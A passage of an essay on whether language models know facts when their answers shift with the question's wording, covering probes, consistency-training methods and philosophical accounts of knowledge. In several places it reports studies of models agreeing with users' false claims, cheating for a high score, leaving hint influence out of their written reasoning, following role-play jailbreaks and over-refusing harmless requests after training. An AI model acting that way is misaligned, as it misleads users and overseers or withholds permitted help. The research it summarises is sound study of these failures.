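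The woman, however, can use what she knows to reject the wrong names and pick out the right one. When Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma to judge the candidate answers about the bus, it gave the correct "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" exactly the same probability of being true. Only the researchers' probe, trained on answers they had marked, separated the two. Similarly, a botanist can read a tree's age from its rings, but this doesn't mean the tree knows its age.

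This is the main reason to say that knowledge must be able to guide what its owner does. AI researchers commonly use a version of this idea when they call a system "knowledge-based", meaning that it would have behaved differently if its knowledge had been different. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots fail this test. A chatbot may state the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. People would connect the rules to their moves, but in his view a chatbot only continues patterns, one found in books about the rules and another in records of games. He imagines training a model on texts that describe the rules wrongly but report games correctly. He thinks it would learn both without detecting the conflict. More training would make such conflicts rarer without creating the missing connection.

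Broersen's argument doesn't apply directly to a model that switches between Berlin and Hamburg, because he makes an exception for stating facts. In that case he takes what a chatbot says at face value as what it knows, so the two can't differ and the chatbot can't have hidden knowledge. He doesn't discuss probes. His view is also awkward for fragile answers, since we would have to credit a model with both claims if it answered Berlin to one wording and Hamburg to another.

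His general claim also looks too strong. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents about baking, and the models used the false temperature when they wrote code for an oven, so a fact learned from one kind of text affected another kind of task. When Villuri and colleagues let their smallest model write out its reasoning before it answered, its accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, which is hard to explain if nothing a model writes ever affects what it writes next. The chess example may show that these connections are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are absent.

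If knowledge has to guide behaviour, it is reasonable to require that the internal state affect something the model does under ordinary conditions. Requiring the belief to control every answer would be too strict, because the woman with the name on the tip of her tongue would then fail. The smallest model's grasp of which conclusions were valid comes close to meeting the weaker requirement, since most of it showed in the model's answers after four worked examples. It resembles the packed glass, whose fragility we can reveal by removing the foam. The ranking of "Volvo Buses" above "BMW Group" doesn't meet the requirement on present evidence, because none of the output scores the researchers tried put "Volvo Buses" ahead.

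For the capital of Germany, researchers would train a single probe on ordinary questions and apply it, without retraining, to the model's activations after both the short and the long wording. If the probe favoured Berlin both times while the model answered "Hamburg" to the long wording, they could then alter the activations that the probe reads and check whether the model still answered the short wording correctly. If it did, the probe was detecting information that the model did not use to produce its answer. If the answer changed, what the probe detected had helped produce "Berlin", and a defender could fairly say that the model still had the belief when it answered "Hamburg".

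## Training models to answer consistently

If a model answers "Berlin" to one wording of a question and "Hamburg" to another, its makers can try to train the difference away. Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to different versions of a prompt. A common recipe has four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is the capital of Germany?"
2. Make a variant with the same correct answer, by rewording the question or adding a hint such as "I think it's Hamburg."
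3. Record the model's own answer to the clean prompt.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model responds to the variant more as it did to the clean prompt.

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the loss for this whole family of methods in one line:

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is the question, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of putting it to the model. The researchers compare the values of f, which may be the model's outputs or its activations, and d measures the distance between them. E is the average over questions and pairs of versions.

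In the earlier invented figures, the model gave Berlin a probability of 0.90 after the short wording and 0.40 after the long one. With the short wording as the clean prompt, the target is "Berlin". If d is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target, the loss on the long wording is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Raising the probability of Berlin after the long wording to 0.99 would reduce the loss to about 0.01.

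Nobody had to look up the capital of Germany to do this. Developers like the method partly because it needs no answer key.

### Matching outputs and activations

Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT to fill in the same blank in differently worded sentences. If P and Q are the probabilities that the model gives the candidate answers after two wordings, their loss adds up

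D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)

over all pairs of wordings, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They trained on three kinds of fact, such as the original language of a film, and tested on 25 others. The share of facts that BERT got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. But more than half of this gain didn't depend on the new loss, because continuing BERT's ordinary training on the same sentences had already raised the share to 30.9%.

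Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) studied hints rather than paraphrases in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason through multiple-choice questions, then trained it to produce the same reasoning when the user suggested an answer. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. Before training, suggesting a particular wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often on new tasks. This effect fell to 3 points after training, and to 16 points in a control model trained on its own answers to prompts without hints.

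Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method, BCT, with a new one that they call activation consistency training, or ACT. Its loss is the average, over layers l and positions t in the prompt, of

‖hₜ,ₗ(variant) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(clean)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h⁰ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end, since training on every position made the model behave erratically. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

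| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points. Gemini, which had the least room to improve, showed the smallest gains.

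A later method, described in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), compares rates instead of single answers. It rewards a model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the hint as without it. In the researchers' tests, this worked at least as well as BCT. They also found that BCT made the model less likely to mention a hint in its reasoning when the hint still changed its answer, so a user who read the reasoning lost a useful warning. The new method mostly avoided this.

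### Many wordings in the training text

Developers can also vary the text from which a model first learns a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could memorise the text and still fail to answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. When the biographies appeared in several wordings and with their sentences in different orders, the model could usually answer. Varied text therefore seems to help a model store a fact in a form it can use to answer new questions. The model in the Berlin and Hamburg case may not have stored the fact in such a form.

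The amount of training text may also affect consistency. Elazar and colleagues measured how often models of one type gave the same answer when the wording changed, and found 31.5% agreement after training on 100 million tokens and 50.6% after a billion. But a smaller model trained on only a million tokens scored 37.1%, so agreement doesn't always rise with more text.

Varied text can implant falsehoods too, as it did in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

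### Stable falsehoods

Suppose a researcher happens to use the long wording of the question about Germany's capital as the clean prompt. The model's most probable answer to it is Hamburg, so Hamburg becomes the target. Given the short wording, the model assigns Hamburg a probability of only 0.02, so the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training lowers the loss by making Hamburg more probable. If training succeeds, a model that was right about half the time will be wrong every time, even though every measure of agreement will have improved.

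This happens in practice, because models are often wrong on clean prompts. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four consistency methods to two small models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. The hint named the correct answer in 239 of their 1,213 training questions. BCT trained Gemma 2 2B towards a wrong answer on 144 of those 239 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B on 114, because the models had given those wrong answers without the hint.

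A model can also reduce the consistency loss by ignoring the question. When Elazar and colleagues dropped ordinary training and kept only their consistency loss, BERT's consistency rose to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have been more accurate, at 24.4%, and perfectly consistent.

The usual remedy is to add a second term that rewards correct answers. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for yes-or-no questions about medical images, with the loss

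L = L_consistency + λ L_accuracy

where λ sets the weight of the second term. A model that answered yes about every image would have a consistency loss of zero, but the accuracy term would penalise it whenever the right answer was no. The remedy gives up the method's main attraction, since somebody now has to supply the right answers.

Africa and Mani looked for the same problem in behaviour. They deliberately gave models a defect, then applied consistency training to see whether the defect grew or shrank. One defect was agreeing with users who stated a false greatest common divisor and asked whether it was right. ACT raised the rate at which these models confirmed the error by an average of 18.8 percentage points. BCT raised it by 10.0 points but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so the increase could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results to how the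 models behaved before consistency training. The models in the earlier work mostly behaved well on clean prompts, whereas theirs often gave the bad answer there too, which made it a bad target for training.

ACT lowered the rate of another defect, cheating to get a high score, by 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies a lot from one prompt to another and reinforces behaviour that is already uniform. If they are right, it may affect factual answers in the same way. A model that repeats a popular misconception for nine out of ten wordings of a question, and answers the tenth correctly, would probably stop giving the correct answer.

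### Ignoring too much

A model choosing between Berlin and Hamburg should answer Berlin when asked "Which of these is the capital of Germany?" and Hamburg when asked "Which of these is not the capital of Germany?", even though the prompts differ by only one word. Answering Berlin both times would be as wrong as changing its answer for no reason.

Consistency training doesn't train a model to distinguish prompt changes that should alter the answer from those that shouldn't. The answer is supposed to stay the same in every training pair, so a model that ignored all small changes to a prompt would score perfectly. If an automatic paraphraser sometimes drops a "not", the model also learns to overlook negation. Models of BERT's generation already handled negation poorly. Elazar and colleagues cite studies in which models failed to distinguish "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when they filled in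 the next word.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use two mathematical terms for the distinction. Let x be a prompt, g a change to it, and f(x) the model's answer to x.

- **Invariance:** f(g(x)) = f(x). The answer should stay the same, as with a paraphrase.
- **Equivariance:** f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). The answer should change in a corresponding way g′, as when the question gains a "not".

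They propose losses that cover both. If x₁ contradicts x₂, for example, the loss penalises a model that calls both true. Training on such pairs should discourage a model from ignoring a "not", provided someone has identified which changes matter. Pres and colleagues consider it an open question when consistency training makes a model harmfully rigid.

Consistency training has made some models too rigid. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests in disguise, such as a request for drug recipes presented as role-play. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of disguised requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests in a similar style that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. With ACT, the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests, but the disguised requests succeeded 52.2% of the time. Irpan and colleagues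 expect that adding harmless requests to the training would help.

Gupta and colleagues measured how training changes a model's response to correct and incorrect hints. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint, and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

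This is less serious than it sounds, because to accept only the correct hints on these questions, a model would have to recognise an answer it couldn't produce, like the woman with an actor's name on the tip of her tongue. The hints in training were also wrong 80% of the time, so it was sensible to ignore them, though it wouldn't be if the user were usually right.

When Gupta and colleagues adjusted BCT's targets to allow for hints being correct, the models still didn't learn to prefer correct hints, and mostly resisted wrong ones less. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising experiment by Wang and colleagues, who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whatever the hint. Those models still did well when the hint was right.

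### Kinds of change absent from training

Training a model on one kind of prompt change often makes its answers more consistent under other kinds, but the improvement varies. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 only on prompts that suggested an answer, then tested it on eight other influences. Asking "Are you sure?" made the model abandon a correct answer 50% of the time before training and 17% after. A wrong argument in the prompt raised the rate of the matching wrong answer by 67 percentage points before training and 59 after. When the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping their order changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. They suspect that the order effect was hard to fix because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore.

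Paraphrase training has similar limits. Elazar and colleagues made a version of BERT that was more consistent on simple facts, but it did no better than the original on reworded reading-comprehension questions. The choice of training paraphrases may be part of the reason. *Hallucination-R1* points out that researchers usually pick paraphrases that are varied and keep the same meaning, without checking which wordings expose a model's errors.

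Even moving the same hint within the prompt can undo much of the benefit of training. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. Among hints that had about equal influence before training, ACT removed 82% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for those placed after them. Training with BCT on hints in four positions helped with hints at the end of the prompt, but for Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the front.

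They also looked at a few attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. Before training, these heads had carried the hints' influence to the answer. In the trained models, resetting them to their values without the hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors. So training seems to have reduced the hint's influence through these heads without eliminating it.

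This is a serious gap for the safety condition. Someone who types "I think it's Hamburg" before a list of options could just as easily have typed it after the list, so both prompts are nearby cases. A test that used only the trained position would make the answer look much safer than it is.

### Drilled answers

Suppose the training works, and the model answers "Berlin" to every nearby wording of the question, with or without a hint. Its answer then has method-wide safety with respect to changes in the prompt. One might still object that the model has only learned to pass the test.

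That can't be the whole objection, because schoolchildren learn capitals by drilling with flashcards and we say that they know them. The source of the answers matters more. A child who copied the answers from an atlas knows the capitals once she has learned the cards, but one who wrote down her first guesses is no better off than the student who memorised the result of a coin toss. Consistency training is like the second case, because it trains the model on its own first answers.

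Those answers need not be guesses. If the model answers "Berlin" to the clean prompt because its training text reliably gives Berlin as the capital, consistency training extends a well-founded answer to wordings where the model used to fail. This should also satisfy an explanationist, since the fact that Berlin is the capital explains the text, the text explains the first answer, and the first answer explains the later ones.

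The case is different when the first answer was itself a matter of chance. Chua and colleagues drew their target answers at temperature 1. In the earlier example where Berlin's score was ahead by 3, a draw at that temperature gives Hamburg 1 time in 21. Suppose that a single draw supplied the target for every wording of the question, and that the model then learned it thoroughly. If the draw was Berlin, the model will answer correctly a thousand times out of a thousand. But the same procedure, applied to the same model, could have made it answer Hamburg a thousand times. The luck is now in the training instead of the prompt. (Drawing a new target for each wording would reduce the danger, because Berlin would nearly always be in the majority.)

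Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle is lucky to have the information in it. The model's luck is worse, because it already had whatever information its text contained and might still have ended up with the wrong answer.

Consistency training also makes evidence from inside the model harder to interpret. ACT trains the model to make its activations after one version of a prompt more like those after another. If a probe then finds that the model represents "Berlin is the capital of Germany" as true after both versions, the training may have produced the match, so it is poor evidence that the model had a stable belief before training. The model may have one now, but to find out, a researcher would have to ask questions that the training didn't cover, such as the earlier one about visiting the German parliament.

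## Whether fragile but usually correct answers can be knowledge

Suppose there are ten ordinary ways to ask what Germany's capital is, and a user is equally likely to type any of them. A model answers "Berlin" to nine and "Hamburg" to the tenth. It uses greedy decoding, so it always gives the same answer to the same wording. Nora types one of the nine, reads "Berlin" and believes it. Does the model know that Berlin is the capital, and does Nora?

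If the model uses one method for all ten wordings, then by the standard of method-wide safety neither it nor Nora knows the answer, because an ordinary wording would have produced a false one. This also assumes that the model has something enough like beliefs to assess, but readers who doubt that can consider only Nora, who does have beliefs. Philosophers dispute method-wide safety, however, and a model that is right nine times out of ten is plainly better informed than one that guesses.

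### Parachutes and newspapers

Pritchard would deny that Nora knows. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is appropriate to trust something to do a job only if it could not easily fail to do it.
2. Something can have a high probability of success and still be such that it could easily fail.
3. Knowledge has a similar requirement. A person knows something only if the way they formed the belief could not easily have led to a false one.
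4. Generative AI usually gives true answers, but it could easily give false ones.
5. So a person who believes an answer only because generative AI gave it does not know that it is true.

To support the first two premises, he imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. He thinks nobody should trust it, or a car that barely starts each morning. He adds that skydivers carry a reserve parachute because, with two, they could not easily be left without one that works. This example supports his view less than it seems to, because a skydiver who cared only about probability would also carry a reserve. If each parachute fails 1% of the time, independently, a second one cuts the chance of a fatal fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

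The lottery case supports the third premise better. Pritchard imagines a friend tearing up your ticket purely because of the long odds, without checking the result. You would be appalled, and would say the friend didn't know the ticket had lost. Anyone who agrees can't argue that Nora knows just because the model is right 90% of the time, since the friend's odds of being right were far better.

A 2005 version of Pritchard's safety condition, quoted in Newton's (2020) *The epistemic significance of modal factors*, required a belief to be true only in "most nearby possible worlds". If we extend that version to every answer the method might give, Nora knows, because the answer is correct for nine wordings in ten. But the person who goes by the odds would then also know that the ticket will lose, because it loses in nearly all nearby worlds. Pritchard's later version allows no false belief in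 the closest worlds, and Nora fails it if the tenth wording is as close as the other nine.

The argument then depends on the fourth premise. Pritchard gives three kinds of evidence for it, none of them from tests with paraphrases. Chatbots invent facts and even sources to support them. Systems that describe images can make serious mistakes after changes to the pixels that nobody can see. And when a user points out a false statement, the chatbot usually withdraws it at once, which suggests to Pritchard that it never treated accuracy as necessary for a good answer. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase from Johan Fredrikzon.

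This evidence shows that the source is fragile, but it doesn't follow that each of its answers is. The flawed parachute differs from a batch of a hundred parachutes in which 99 are sound and one is sewn shut. Both fail 1% of the time, but a person wearing a sound parachute from the batch is in no danger when they pull the cord. They could easily have picked up the bad one, but someone who wants to know the capital of Germany is in no danger of asking for an obscure legal precedent by mistake. A list of chatbot errors is equally compatible with a model that nearly fails on every question and one that is reliable on most questions and very unreliable on the rest. An invented court case is good evidence that the model could easily mislead a lawyer, but very little evidence that it could easily have been wrong about Germany's capital.

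If indifference to truth made answers unsafe, it would make every answer unsafe. But a thermometer is also indifferent to truth, and its readings can still be safe. The quick retractions don't show much about accuracy either, because models also withdraw correct answers, as GPT-3.5 often did in tests by Chua and colleagues. The image example comes closest to supporting the premise, since the system describes one picture correctly and an almost identical one wrongly. But researchers usually have to search for such pixel changes, so further argument is needed to show that one could easily have happened by accident.

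In Nora's case, the evidence is of the right kind because the model fails on the same question she asked, in a tenth wording that she could easily have typed. That failure, not the fact that generative AI produced the answer, seems a good reason to deny that she knows. If the model had answered "Berlin" to all ten wordings, Pritchard's list of errors would not show that she had been lucky.

He could reply that she believes it only because an AI said so, and that people who form beliefs this way end up wrong on all sorts of subjects. But a respected newspaper also makes mistakes, and it might well fail if judged by everything it prints. He still holds that its readers can learn the lottery result from it, because newspapers take great care over lottery results in particular. If we may assess a newspaper one subject at a time, we may do the same with a chatbot.

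### Drawing the boundary

This suggests a more moderate position, that models know things only in subjects where their answers are stable. Jacomy and Borra's results on birth dates fit this position well, since GPT-4's answers hardly varied for very famous people but varied a good deal for obscure ones. A defender could say that the model knew when Steve Jobs was born but not when a minor singer was, even if it happened to get the singer's date right.

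Whether Nora's answer is reliable enough to count as knowledge depends on how we describe its subject, so the generality problem arises for subjects as well as methods. Suppose the model answers correctly in all ten wordings for 49 other European countries. If the subject is European capitals, the model makes one error in 500 prompts. If the subject is the capital of Germany, it makes one error in ten. If the subject is European capitals, excluding the one wording that causes the error, it makes none.

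Testers could draw the boundary around the questions that the model answers correctly in every wording. That boundary would be accurate, but it would add nothing to method-wide safety, which already assesses each question separately. To be useful to anyone else, a boundary has to follow a feature that people can recognise before they see the test results, such as a subject's fame or the number of web pages about it. Such features are only rough guides. The question about Germany's capital would fall inside a boundary based on any of them, although the model gets it wrong in one wording.

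Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that users can rely on a boundary of this kind. He points out that a chatbot has no single error rate, because the rate depends on the topic and the wording of the prompt, and that one chatbot's error rates can't be used to estimate another's. A chatbot may also change between visits, so a boundary that was accurate when drawn may later be wrong. When a company fixes an answer that people have mocked in public, it may have improved the model generally or only patched that answer.

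Users can't easily see the boundary during a conversation, either, because a chatbot's prose doesn't get noticeably worse when it moves from Steve Jobs to the minor singer. People who write fluently about high-energy physics usually know some physics, because they tend to learn the subject along with its vocabulary. Magnus argues that the same isn't true of chatbots, since they are trained to produce an expert's style whether or not the content is right.

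Users may not need to be able to tell stable answers from fragile ones in order to gain knowledge from the stable ones. A driver in an ordinary county knows that she is looking at a barn even if she has never checked the county for façades. Likewise, a person may learn a fact from a chatbot's thoroughly stable answer without being able to show that the answer was stable. She lacks the assurance that she knows it. People are often in that position with childhood memories, some of which are accurate and some of which they have put together from photographs.

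Magnus also gives a reason to doubt that any subject is secure. He thinks a chatbot has a model of what people say but no separate model of what they are talking about. Like Broersen, he illustrates this with chess. A language model trained on games and conversations about chess might play quite well but sometimes tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer when it was supposed to move. He accepts that researchers found something like a picture of the board inside a model trained only on games of Othello. But a chatbot's training text mixes such games with everything else, including Shakespeare's Othello, so he thinks some conversations will inevitably make it go wrong. He may be right, but the safety condition concerns conversations that could easily have happened, and his argument doesn't establish whether any of the bad ones are among them.

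### Attention and stakes

David Lewis thought that the standard for using the word "know" is higher in some conversations than in others. As Newton sets out Lewis's account, "S knows p" is true if S's evidence rules out every possibility in which p is false, except those that the speakers are properly ignoring. By Lewis's Rule of Attention, speakers are not ignoring a possibility if they are thinking about it, however far-fetched, so the evidence has to rule it out.

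A pair of stories by the philosopher Keith DeRose shows the appeal of this idea. In the first, Hannah and her wife drive past their bank on a Friday with cheques to deposit. The queues are long, and it doesn't matter when they deposit the cheques. Hannah says she knows the bank will be open the next morning, because she was there on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In the second story, they will default on their mortgage unless they deposit the cheques before Monday, and her wife remarks that banks sometimes change their hours. Hannah now says she doesn't know. She has the same evidence in both stories, but what she says sounds right each time. On Lewis's account, this is because Hannah could properly ignore a change of hours until her wife mentioned it.

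Nora might go through something similar. While doing a crossword, she says she knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Later she has to hand in papers at an embassy in the German capital by Monday, and is about to buy a nonrefundable train ticket. Her brother mentions that the model gives a different city for some wordings of the question, and she decides she had better not claim to know.

Under Lewis's definition, the tenth wording doesn't count against her directly. If she had typed it, Berlin would still have been the capital, so her belief that Berlin is the capital is true in that possibility, and her evidence doesn't have to rule it out. But her brother's remark raises another possibility, that the capital is some other city and "Berlin" is one of the model's mistakes, and a single reply from the model can't rule that out.

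The tenth wording counts directly if we keep method-wide safety and let the conversation affect which cases are close. Newton draws on Karen Lewis's proposal that closeness depends on relevance to the conversation as well as on similarity. On this view, when Hannah's wife mentions the bank's hours, she brings the case in which the hours have changed close enough to make Hannah's belief unsafe. Nora's brother would do the same with the tenth wording.

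It then sounds as if he had destroyed her knowledge by speaking. DeRose thinks this confuses a change in what the speakers mean by "know" with a change in Nora. On his view, "Nora knows" can be true over the crossword and false at the ticket office. Other philosophers, such as Jason Stanley, hold that the consequences of being wrong can affect whether someone knows something. The usual worry is that these consequences have no bearing on whether the belief is true. If they can still matter, it's hard to explain why your month of birth can't affect whether you know that Jupiter is the largest planet.

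Newton suggests that defenders of safety could avoid this worry by calculating probabilities only over the cases that are relevant in the conversation. The probability that Hannah's bank will be open is then 1 until her wife speaks and less than 1 afterwards, so the conversation does affect something connected with truth. If we apply this to Nora's case, the probability that the model's answer is true is 1 over the nine wordings she and her brother have in mind, and 0.9 once he mentions the tenth.

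This is consistent, but the figure of 1 is hard to accept. If Nora could as easily have typed the tenth wording as any other, her chance of reading "Hamburg" was one in ten, whatever her brother said afterwards. The contextual view also seems to favour the uninformed, because a user who has never heard of prompt fragility could truly say that she knows, while a better-informed colleague who read the same answer could not.

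Lewis's view does better as an account of how people talk. A teacher checking whether a model can help with geography homework may say it knows the capitals of Europe, while a tester who spends all day rewording prompts may say it doesn't. If Lewis is right, they don't contradict each other, because the tester must consider wordings that the teacher can ignore. Some disputes over whether "the AI knows" may be like this, and people could settle them by agreeing on which wordings they care about.

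### Knowing better or worse

Another option is to say that knowledge comes in degrees, rather than answering yes or no. Stephen Hetherington has argued that a person can know the same fact better or worse, and the conditional probabilities in Roush's account already make tracking a matter of degree. In the simplest version, a model's degree of knowledge is the share of ordinary wordings it answers correctly. Nora's model knows the capital of Germany to degree 0.9, a model that is right in all ten wordings knows it fully, and one that is right in five knows it to degree 0.5.

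This has two advantages. A single odd answer in a hundred no longer outweighs all the others, and nobody has to choose the threshold that Hornischer's probabilistic notion of robustness requires, which the model would pass at 0.85 but fail at 0.95.

But judging knowledge by the share of correct answers puts the lottery cases in the wrong order. Suppose a lottery has 14 million tickets, and a careful newspaper misprints one result in 10,000. Someone who believes from the odds alone that a ticket has lost will be wrong about one time in 14 million. Someone who believes the winning number printed in the newspaper will be wrong one time in 10,000. On the simple version, the first person therefore has a better claim to knowledge than the newspaper reader. Yet the reader appears to know which number won, while the first person doesn't appear to know that the ticket has lost.

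A defender of degrees could instead measure how unusual a prompt has to be before the model goes wrong. A model that fails only when the question is buried in a page of gibberish would then know the answer better than one that fails on an everyday paraphrase, even if each failed on a tenth of the prompts in some test. The person with the lottery ticket would score badly, since only a few balls had to fall differently to make their belief false. Nora's model would also score badly, because although it makes few errors, one of them is on a prompt that differs as little as possible from the original.

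Degrees of knowledge measured this way are degrees of safety, which seem reasonable to report about a model. This leaves open how safe a belief must be to count as knowledge without qualification. People who use the model's answers may need to decide that, particularly when they combine several. Suppose Nora plans a tour of seven capitals, relying for each on an answer that the model gives correctly in nine wordings out of ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all seven answers are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, even though she knows each one to degree 0.9.

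### Knowing when asked in one way

Most English speakers have the word "dreamt" in their vocabulary, but many would struggle if asked for a word ending in "mt". Do they know such a word? Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain what people do, we have to specify both the information they possess and the conditions under which they can access it.

The published version of *Fragmentation and Information Access* represents a mental state with an "access table", which lists the information available for each purpose, or each way of eliciting information. The later paper *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) represents a single state of mind with a family of credence functions (assignments of degrees of confidence), each tied to the condition under which the person has to choose.

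This suits language models well. When a model gives Berlin a high probability after a short wording and a much lower one after a long wording, it is unclear which probability is its real degree of belief. An access table can record both. We could say that the model knows the capital relative to the short wording but not relative to the long one. Nora's model would know it relative to nine wordings, including the one she typed.

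Such knowledge may be too easy to have. If every string of characters has its own row in the table, any model that answers a question correctly knows the answer relative to the prompt that produced it, even if it picked the city at random. A critic and a defender could then agree on the whole table and still disagree about whether the model knows. Elga and Rayo don't think one favourable row is enough. They explicitly deny that a person is confident of a claim exactly when some row of her table records confidence in it.

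The rows need some basis other than the researcher's convenience. One possible basis is real divisions in how the model stores a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) looked for divisions between question formats, such as open questions, sentences with a blank to fill in, multiple choice, and statements to judge true or false. It tested the model OLMo-3-7B on 230 simple facts at 105 saved stages of its training. If the model kept each fact in one place, then once it could retrieve a fact in one format, it should also have been able to retrieve it in any other format it had already learned to handle. In 47.9% of the cases that could be tested, it had not done so by the expected stage. For a model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

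Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for small sets of components that a model needs for one fact in one format. In a typical example, about the official languages of countries, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by between 29% and 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The model apparently used partly different components to name a country's official language and to pick it from a list.

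This gives the relative view some support, but not in Nora's case, because her ten wordings are all open questions. Elhelo and colleagues found each set of components using five wordings of the question in one format, then tested it on two wordings not used in the search. Switching off the components still damaged the model's answers, so different wordings in one format seem to depend on many of the same parts. The evidence is indirect, because a search that averages over five wordings will favour whatever they have in common. If formats are the natural rows, all ten of Nora's wordings belong in one row, and in that row the model is sometimes wrong.

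The comparison with "dreamt" is also imperfect because a person who can't think of a word ending in "mt" usually draws a blank rather than confidently offering a wrong word. If Nora's model had answered "I don't know" to the tenth wording, we could naturally say that it had the information but couldn't get at it. But it answered "Hamburg", so that row of its table contains a falsehood. Elga and Rayo mean their tables to cover confused people as well as forgetful ones, but we are much less inclined to say that a confused person knows.

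*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations of limited access to information. Roughly, a person may have separate bodies of information for different conditions, which is fragmentation, or a single representation of the facts that takes work to use. Perhaps the tenth wording is just harder for the model to process. The results on question formats favour fragmentation, at least for the well-known facts in those tests, but the question is open for paraphrases. Difficulty in processing might excuse the model, since a person who misreads a convoluted question may still know the answer. But that excuse applies only if the question really is convoluted, and Nora's tenth wording is ordinary.

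### Abilities and definitions

A basketball player who makes nine free throws out of ten knows how to shoot free throws. Someone can have a skill despite failing at a rate that would rule out knowing a fact, if knowledge of facts requires safety. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They distinguish it from the worldly knowledge that people ordinarily have, and ask how far a language model's abilities come with the structured models of the world that cognitive scientists study.

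On this account, Nora's model can keep its instrumental knowledge of capitals despite the tenth wording, because it has the ability to answer such questions and usually exercises it successfully. It might even have the ability without any belief about Germany. The distinction explains why it seems too harsh to say that the model knows nothing about Germany and too generous to say that it knows the capital. But the distinction doesn't help Nora much, because she wants to know which city is the capital. For that she has to rely on the ability having succeeded this time, and even a very good ability sometimes fails.

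Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. The definitions draw on ideas such as true belief, justification and intellectual virtue, and none includes a modal condition such as safety or sensitivity. Yet Fierro and colleagues think a test of what a model knows should include paraphrases of the question.

These two choices can be compatible if paraphrases serve as evidence of belief. Someone who defines knowledge as true belief has to find out whether the model believes that Berlin is the capital. The answer "Hamburg" is a reason to doubt this, but the nine answers of "Berlin" support it. On this definition, the model may well know that Berlin is the capital and have had a lapse when it answered "Hamburg". For a defender of safety, the nearby error on the tenth wording would be enough to deny the model knowledge, even if we were certain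 that it firmly believed Berlin was the capital when it answered Nora.

Two researchers can therefore run the same paraphrase test, get the same nine correct answers out of ten, and reach opposite conclusions while agreeing about the data. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things. Because the definitions didn't mention nearby cases, we can't infer from the preferences how many respondents would have counted the tenth wording against the model.

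### What to do with one answer

Nora has one reply on her screen, and it happens to be correct. The table shows what each position implies about her and what she should do.

| Position | Does she know? | Advice about a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | No | Don't believe it without independent support |
| Restriction by subject | Depends on how we draw the subject | Rely on it for well-documented subjects and check the rest |
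| Contextual standards | Yes over the crossword, no at the ticket office | Check when a mistake would be costly or someone has raised a specific doubt |
| Degrees | To a degree | Rely on it as far as its record on the question justifies |
| Relative to a way of asking | In the wording she typed | Ask in the way the model handles best |

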